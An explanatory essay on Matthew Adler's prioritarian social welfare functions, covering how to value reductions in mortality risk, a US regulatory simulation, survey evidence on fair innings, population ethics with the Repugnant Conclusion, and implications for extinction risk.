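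No choice of γ removes every advantage of being better off. Suppose Ellie and Frank are the same age and would each have a lifetime well-being of 40 if they died now. If saved, Ellie would reach 90 and Frank 80. Saving Ellie therefore results in lifetime well-being levels of 90 and 40, compared with 80 and 40 if Frank is saved. Any rule that respects the Pareto principle and treats people impartially must prefer saving Ellie, even if she will do better only because Frank's health is about to decline. Adler concedes that many people will find this troubling.

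Policies rarely save a known person for certain. They lower many people's risks slightly, so the analyst needs the social value of risk reduction (SVRR), the gain in social welfare per unit of reduction in a given person's risk of death. For the ex post rule,

SVRR = expected g(w) if the person survives this year − g(w) if they die now

The utilitarian version leaves out g. CBA instead uses the value of statistical life (VSL), the rate at which the person would trade money for safety:

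VSL = utilitarian SVRR / expected well-being from an extra dollar this year

VSL therefore climbs steeply with income, since richer people usually have more to lose by dying and each dollar matters less to them.

### The US simulation

In his 2025 book, Adler estimates these values for a model of the United States. The population is divided into 25 equal groups, one for each combination of age (20, 30, 40, 50 or 60) and fifth of the income distribution. Average income after taxes and transfers ranges from $21,961 in the poorest fifth to $134,840 in the richest, and incomes rise and fall over a lifetime. Survival rates come from US life tables, adjusted because richer people live longer. Well-being in a year is the logarithm of income minus the logarithm of $1,000, so a year with an income of $1,000 adds no well-being to a life.

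The table gives the value of the same small cut in this year's risk of death, with the poorest 60-year-olds set at 1.

| Method | Age 20, poorest | Age 20, richest | Age 60, poorest | Age 60, richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSL | 0.9 | 10.5 | 1.0 | 12.6 |
| Utilitarian SVRR | 2.8 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Ex post SVRR, γ = 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Ex post SVRR, γ = 2 | 12.2 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

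At a given age, utilitarianism values safety for the richest about twice as highly as for the poorest, while VSL values it about 11 times as highly. Most of that gap arises because a dollar adds about six times as much well-being at the poorest group's income as at the richest group's. VSL also rises between ages 20 and 40 before it falls, because 20-year-olds earn little and can't easily give up income for safety. All three SVRRs fall steadily with age.

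These figures depend on how the analyst compares people with different tastes. In another version of the model, Adler gives half of each group more cautious preferences about income and scales well-being so that everyone has the same level at $1,000 a year and the same higher level at $1 million. For the cautious half of the poorest 20-year-olds, the utilitarian figure is 6.1 instead of 2.8, and the prioritarian figure at γ = 1 is 4.6 instead of 5.3.

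The choice of rule also affects how much a government should spend on safety. Suppose a regulation cuts everyone's risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000 and costs everyone the same amount. A utilitarian will accept a cost of up to $50 per person, and an ex post prioritarian up to $65 at γ = 1 and $94 at γ = 2. If people pay in proportion to income, these limits rise to averages of $73, $105 and $165. If everyone pays equally but only 20-year-olds benefit, the limits are $72, $118 and $223. If only 60-year-olds benefit, they are $27, $24 and $20.

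Prioritarians will pay more for the general reduction because an early death leaves someone with low lifetime well-being, while the cost falls on people who survive the year and usually live longer. The violation of ex ante Pareto also starts to matter in practice here. In the model, a 20-year-old in the poorest fifth would give up about $14 for a 1-in-100,000 cut in risk. At γ = 2, the ex post rule would approve charging that person up to about $46 for the same cut. A $30 charge would therefore count as an improvement under the rule, even though it would make every member of the group worse off in expectation.

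### Do people agree that the young should come first?

The prioritarian preference for the young matches an older idea in medical ethics called fair innings, which holds that when two patients would gain equally from treatment, the younger one has the stronger claim. In *Fair Innings*, Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2025) tested whether the public agrees, using an online survey of about 2,000 people in France in January 2022. Respondents chose which of two patients should get the only available treatment, or said they were indifferent. The patients differed in age, and the survey described their past and future lives as equally pleasant.

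When a 40-year-old and a 60-year-old would each gain 20 years, 41% of respondents chose the younger patient. The share was 47% for a 20-year-old against a 60-year-old, and 56% for a 60-year-old against an 80-year-old. Across the questions with equal gains, about a third were indifferent and about a fifth chose the older patient. Indifference is consistent with utilitarianism, since the gains are equal, but also with a refusal to rank patients at all.

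Other questions help to separate these explanations. When the 40-year-old would gain 40 years and the 60-year-old 20, just under half of respondents chose the younger patient, more than a third were still indifferent and almost 15% chose the older one. Neither utilitarians nor prioritarians can be indifferent in that case, because treating the younger patient produces lives of 80 and 60 years, while treating the older one produces lives of 40 and 80. Many respondents seem to have applied a rule of equal treatment that no SWF captures.

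At the other extreme, 17.5% would rather give the 40-year-old one extra year than give the 60-year-old 20. If well-being is proportional to years lived, that choice implies a γ of about 5.7 or more. The survey therefore moderately supports fair innings but gives very little guidance on γ. The sample was also more educated than the French population and had a smaller share of people over 65, who might have answered differently.

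### What US agencies do

US agencies depart from textbook CBA by using one average VSL for everyone, about $10 million in Adler's account. This avoids giving the rich priority, but it also values saving a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old equally. Some economists would use a fixed value for each expected year of life saved, which favours the young only because they have more years left.

For a short time, federal guidance also allowed agencies to weight dollars by how much an extra dollar is worth to people at different incomes. The Office of Management and Budget added this option in November 2023, when it revised Circular A-4, its guide to regulatory analysis (*Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, 2025). The revision took effect for proposed rules in March 2024 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The office rescinded it in February 2025 and brought back the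 2003 version. In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also revoked the 2023 guidance on analysing federal programmes and reinstated the 1992 text.

Even with the 2023 option, agencies would not have been applying Adler's preferred rule. He says that suitable weights can make CBA approximate utilitarianism when policies have small effects, but that no weights will make it approximate ex post prioritarianism. For example, CBA records a net loss of about $16 for each poor 20-year-old under the $30 safety charge, because they would have paid only $14 for the added safety. That remains a loss under any positive weight, while the ex post rule at γ = 2 counts the policy's effect on them as a gain.

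## Policies that change who will exist

If the same people exist whatever the government does, adding a constant to each person's transformed well-being raises every option's score equally, so it can't change the ranking. But it can when the number of people differs between options. For example, if g is the square root, four people with a well-being of 25 each have a total score of 20, and nine people with a well-being of 4 each have a total score of 18. Adding 5 for each person changes the totals to 40 and 63, which reverses the ranking. The analyst therefore needs a further rule for how good a life must be before adding it improves an outcome.

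Many policies change which people exist. Adler (2009), in *Future Generations*, quotes the philosopher Gregory Kavka, who would never have been born if his father had been on duty one particular weekend. A worldwide policy on population growth would change who has children with whom, and when, eventually producing an entirely different set of people. Suppose a reckless policy leaves those people with poor lives that are still worth living. The policy seems to have harmed none of them, since they would not otherwise have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The problem is awkward for Adler because, in his argument from claims, one outcome can be better than another only by being better for somebody.

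### Can existing be better for someone than never existing?

Suppose Jill exists in one outcome and not in another. One could argue that neither outcome is better for her, because she can't be worse off in an outcome where she doesn't exist. She would then have no claim, and the analyst would ignore her whether her life would be wonderful or full of constant pain.

Adler finds this hard to accept, and it also makes the ranking circular. Suppose Henry's well-being is 5 and Jane doesn't exist in outcome A, Henry is at 6 and Jane at 1 in B, and both are at 4 in C. If we ignore Jane whenever she is missing from one of the two outcomes being compared, B beats A because Henry is better off. C beats B because total well-being is higher and more equally shared. But A beats C because Henry is at 5 instead of 4.

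In 2009 Adler tentatively proposed comparing lives with non-existence the same way he compares lives with each other. He would ask whether a fully informed, rational and self-interested evaluator would prefer living Jill's life to not existing. Jill has a well-being level of zero in any outcome where she doesn't exist, and she has a claim to exist if her life would be better than non-existence.

Adler returned to the claims of possible people in a 2022 handbook chapter and refined the argument in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology* (2024). There he relies on a reply by the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Nils Holtug. They hold that calling Jill's existence better for her means only that, if she exists, that outcome is better for her than the one without her. We don't have to add that a non-existent Jill would be worse off. Adler finds this persuasive but treats it as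 provisional, since many philosophers think such comparisons make no sense. Without these comparisons, he argues, a view based on claims has to be abandoned, because it would imply that a world of wonderful lives is neither better nor worse than a world in which entirely different people have terrible ones.

This makes the comparison intelligible, but it is less certain that the comparison gives Jill a claim. If she is never born, nobody is deprived of anything, so someone can believe that her life would be good for her and still doubt that her absence leaves a claim unmet.

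If we grant these claims, Adler can extend the Pareto and Pigou-Dalton principles to people who exist in only one of the outcomes. Impartiality also applies to them, so when two outcomes contain the same number of people, it doesn't matter who they are. This solves the non-identity problem, because the reckless policy is worse if the people it creates are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived.

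### The Repugnant Conclusion

These principles also lead to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives. Suppose we start with 10 people at a well-being level of 100 and add 1,990 people whose lives are exactly as good as non-existence. Nobody has a claim either way, so the two outcomes are equally good. Sharing the total of 1,000 equally would put all 2,000 people at 0.5. This is an improvement, because a series of Pigou-Dalton transfers can achieve it. Raising everyone to 1 is a further improvement under the Pareto principle. So 2,000 lives at 1 are better than 10 lives at 100, and by impartiality this holds even if none of the original 10 people are among the 2,000.

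Rejecting Pigou-Dalton doesn't avoid the conclusion, because for a utilitarian, sharing the total equally makes no difference and the last step still improves the outcome. Adler identifies one possible way to avoid it. If knowledge always mattered more than pleasure, and lives barely worth living contained no more knowledge than a life at zero, no number of them could outweigh the excellent lives. But then the smallest gain in knowledge would outweigh any amount of pleasure, which is the kind of absolute priority he rejects in leximin.

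Prioritarians reach the Repugnant Conclusion with smaller populations than utilitarians do. If non-existence is set at zero and the transformation function g is the square root, 10 lives at well-being level 100 have a total score of 100, so 101 lives at level 1 rank higher. A utilitarian would need more than 1,000 lives at level 1. The prioritarian therefore prefers an outcome with about a tenth of the total well-being. Adler and Holtug call this the Super-repugnant Conclusion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

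The number of extra lives needed falls as priority for the worse off gets stronger. Under the Atkinson rule, 16 lives at well-being level 1 outweigh 10 at level 100 when γ is 0.9, and 11 are enough when γ is 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the rule comes close to ranking outcomes by the number of people. At γ = 1 or above, the rule fails because g has no finite value at zero. Adler noted this problem in 2009 but left it unresolved. His estimates for US safety regulation use γ = 1 and γ = 2, so those values can't simply be reused here.

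One repair is to put the zero of the scale somewhat below non-existence and subtract g at the level of non-existence from each person's score. The result then depends heavily on how far non-existence is above zero. At γ = 2, outweighing 10 lives that are 100 units better than non-existence takes 20 lives that are only 1 unit better if non-existence is 1 unit above zero, 101 if it is 10 units above, and 506 if it is 100 units above. The choice of zero, already a problem with a fixed population, therefore also determines how repugnant the conclusion is.

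### The objection from spreading well-being

The philosopher Ingmar Persson objects that prioritarians must welcome spreading well-being thinly over more people, even when this lowers total well-being and the smaller population has no inequality to correct.

Holtug accepts that prioritarianism has this implication. In 1999 he thought that a rival view did better in population ethics, but he later called that a mistake. One reason to prefer prioritarianism concerns lives worth not living. Utilitarians and prioritarians both have to say that enough mildly bad lives are worse than a smaller number of extremely miserable ones, but prioritarians require more of the mildly bad lives. The Kolm-Pollak function can illustrate this for negative levels of well-being if it is shifted to give non-existence a score of zero: g(w) = 1 − e^(−λw). With λ = 0.01, it takes 1,710 lives at −1 to be worse than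 10 lives at −100, compared with just over 1,000 for a utilitarian.

Adler's more direct reply is that each of the extra people has a claim to exist, and he asks why enough of these claims shouldn't outweigh those of the few who would lose. A huge population with meagre lives looks squalid from an impersonal point of view, but he thinks the conclusion seems less repugnant when we consider what each life is worth to the person living it.

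The disagreement is over whether a person who never exists is like a person living at zero. Suppose all 101 people exist whatever we do, with 10 at 100 and 91 at zero. The square-root rule ranks putting everyone at 1 higher, again by 101 to 100. Some people will accept that for the sake of the 91, whose lives at zero would be no better than non-existence. But they may see no similar reason to create 91 people who, if not created, would never miss anything. Adler's extension of the argument from claims treats the two cases alike.

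Brown (2007) concludes in *Prioritarianism for variable populations* that the simplest version of prioritarianism is untenable when populations vary, and proposes revised versions. Holtug and Adler defend how the simple version treats these cases, but g is still harder to choose than for a fixed population.

### Critical levels and their cost

An average rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by dividing the total score by the number of people. Critical-level rules avoid it by counting a new life as an improvement only if its well-being is above a critical level, which is set higher than zero. The analyst subtracts g at that level from each person's transformed well-being. The scores below use a critical level of 25 and, for the prioritarian rules, the square root as g.

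| Rule | 10 lives at 100 | 101 lives at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | 1,000 | 101 |
| Total prioritarian | 100 | 101 |
| Average prioritarian | 10 | 1 |
| Critical-level prioritarian | 50 | −404 |

Adler rejects judging these policies by average well-being. If two people are at −100, adding a third at −40 raises the average, although the third person would be better off not existing. Averaging also makes the value of a new life depend on the well-being of people whom the policy doesn't affect. In an example from his 2025 book, Brayden is at 40 and Cindy at 10, and adding Antonio at 30 raises the average from 25 to about 26.7. If Brayden is instead at 100 and Cindy at 60, adding Antonio at 30 lowers the average from 80 to about 63.3.

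Adler wants the analyst to still be able to ignore the dead when a policy might change the number of births. Some rules agree with utilitarianism or prioritarianism when the outcomes being compared contain the same number of people. Of these, only the total and critical-level rules, and others with the same additive form, let the analyst ignore the dead when the number of births might change.

They also fit the ex post treatment of risk. Each possible person contributes

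probability of existing × (expected g(w) if they exist − g(threshold))

where the threshold is the level of non-existence for a total rule and the critical level for a critical-level rule. A 50% chance of a life at 64 adds 4 to the score under the total rule, with non-existence at zero. With a critical level of 25, it adds 1.5.

The drawback of a critical level is that adding lives worth living can make an outcome worse. Under the utilitarian version, which can include negative levels, a critical level of 25 gives a thousand people at 10 a score of −15,000 and 10 people at −100 a score of −1,250. The rule therefore ranks a world where everyone would be better off not existing above one where everyone is glad to exist. Lowering the critical level makes this less severe but brings back something closer to the original problem. Even at 25, the prioritarian version ranks 505 lives at 26 above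 10 lives at 100, which is tolerable only if a life at 26 is a decent one.

In 2009 Adler thought it might be best to keep the total rule and accept the Repugnant Conclusion. In his 2025 book he is agnostic between total and critical-level rules. But his 2024 article makes critical levels hard to defend, because they conflict with the extended Pareto principle. Adding someone with a well-being of 9 is good for her and affects nobody else, yet with a critical level of 25 the prioritarian score falls by 2. Anyone who accepts that possible people have claims whenever their lives would be worth living should therefore choose the total rule.

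### Does every ranking have a repugnant case?

The economist Dean Spears and the philosopher Mark Budolfson, working separately from Adler, have questioned whether avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is a good test of a ranking. *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology or for Public Policy?* (Budolfson and Spears 2022) starts from earlier proofs that we can avoid the conclusion only by giving up some other plausible principle. They then show that every plausible ranking implies some repugnant case if we also consider cases with people whom the choice doesn't affect.

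Average utilitarianism can favour adding many poor lives over adding a few good ones. Suppose 1,000 people will have a wellbeing level of zero whatever we do, and we can add either 5,000 people at 2 or 10 people at 100. The first option brings the average to about 1.67 and the second to about 0.99, so average utilitarianism favours the first.

Critical-level rules ignore unaffected people, so they imply the repugnant conclusion only on a broader definition, under which the choice can also slightly change existing lives. With a critical level of 10, adding 10 people at a wellbeing of 100 raises a utilitarian score by 900, while adding 5,000 people at 2 lowers it by 40,000. But if the second option also gives a million existing people 0.05 each, their total gain of 50,000 turns its score into a rise of 10,000, and it ranks above the first.

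A defender of critical levels can fairly answer that the million small gains produce this result, and that the rule still counts the 5,000 poor lives as making the outcome worse. A defender of averages has a weaker reply, since only the added people gain in the example for averages. The result therefore weakens the case for abandoning the total rule to escape repugnance, but it doesn't show that all the rules are equally repugnant.

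The choice of ranking may also matter less for some policies than for others. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, suggest that, given the facts about climate change, different rankings may support the same response. Such agreement seems less likely when a policy affects whether there will be any future people.

### Extinction and the far future

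Adler presented his work four times between 2019 and 2022 at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival. According to his Duke Law CV, the first talk, at a workshop on extreme technological risks, was about the claims of possible people. None of the publication titles in the CV mentions extinction or artificial intelligence. The formulas above are Adler's, but the calculations below are inferences from them.

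Suppose a disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, cutting each one's lifetime well-being from 100 to 25, and prevent 800 billion future lives at 100. Under total prioritarianism with the square root as g, the deaths are a loss of 40 billion units and the missing lives are a loss of 8,000 billion, 200 times as much. The ratio is about 133 under total utilitarianism and 100 under prioritarianism with a critical level of 25. If we count only people who will exist whatever we do, the missing lives add nothing to the loss.

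Under the total rule, giving priority to the worse off makes unborn people matter more, because the rule treats them as starting from zero, below almost everyone alive. Creating someone with a lifetime well-being of 100 adds 10 to the prioritarian score, while raising someone's lifetime well-being from 25 to 100 by saving their life adds only 5. A utilitarian would score the two at 100 and 75. A prioritarian who thinks saving a life matters more than creating one will have to reject scoring non-existence as zero.

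Total prioritarianism therefore fits well with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism that the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill co-wrote, presents the importance of reducing existential risk as the main practical implication of the total view, on the grounds that humanity could survive for billions of years and the well-being at stake could be astronomically large. This argument also applies when the well-being of the worse off gets extra weight.

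In the example, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth as much as raising about 8 million living people from a well-being level of 16 to 25 for a prioritarian, and about 9 million for a utilitarian. If the same effort could instead raise very badly off people from 1 to 10, the prioritarian figure drops to 3.7 million and the utilitarian one stays at 9 million. Priority can strengthen the case for helping the poorest people now, but a factor of two or three is small compared with a future population hundreds of times larger.

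Priority has a larger effect on which improvements to the future count most. Raising a future person from 100 to 121 adds 1 to the square-root score, which is a tenth of what creating that person at 100 adds. For a utilitarian, the same improvement adds about a fifth as much as creating the person. Total prioritarians should therefore care relatively more than utilitarians about whether people exist and less about making a rich future richer. They also have to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, since on their view 8,100 billion future lives at 1 would be better than 800 billion at 100.

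Miserable lives could affect the conclusion more than any of the considerations above. Adler and Holtug point out that, for a prioritarian, a life below zero takes away more value than a life equally far above zero adds. Suppose every future life has a wellbeing level of either 100 or −100. A utilitarian thinks the future is worth having if fewer than half the lives are bad. Under the Kolm-Pollak rule, it is worth having only if fewer than about 27% are bad when λ = 0.01, or fewer than about 0.7% when λ = 0.05. A strongly prioritarian longtermist might therefore put preventing extreme suffering ahead of preventing extinction.

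A critical level can reverse the verdict even if nobody's life is bad. If the 800 billion future people would each have a well-being level of 16, and the critical level is 25, each of them lowers the prioritarian score by 1. Preventing their existence would then count as a gain of 800 billion, against a loss of 40 billion from the deaths of everyone alive. Adler is agnostic between total and critical-level rules, so his method doesn't settle whether extinction would be a disaster or an improvement unless we know that future lives will be good enough.

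All these sums assume that only finitely many people ever live, as Adler does in his 2025 book. With infinitely many people, two basic principles, Pareto and full impartiality, conflict. Suppose every odd-numbered person has well-being 1 and every even-numbered person has well-being 0, and we raise person 2 to 1. By the Pareto principle, this is an improvement. But there are still infinitely many people at each level, so the new outcome is a rearrangement of the old one, and full impartiality requires us to call them equally good.

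In 2009 Adler suggested settling for impartiality between finitely many people and comparing running totals. One outcome is at least as good as another if, from some date onwards, its total transformed well-being for everyone born up to each point is never lower than the other's. This rule ranks an endless series of good lives above extinction, but we also need a way to weigh probabilities. If humanity might last forever with everyone at a well-being level of 100, the expected total is infinite whether the chance of that is 1% or 99%, so the ex post score is the same after a large reduction in extinction risk as after a tiny one. Adler considered the reply that Earth will end and its population will therefore be finite, but he noted that people might migrate to other planets, in which case we would need to be reasonably certain that the universe itself will end.
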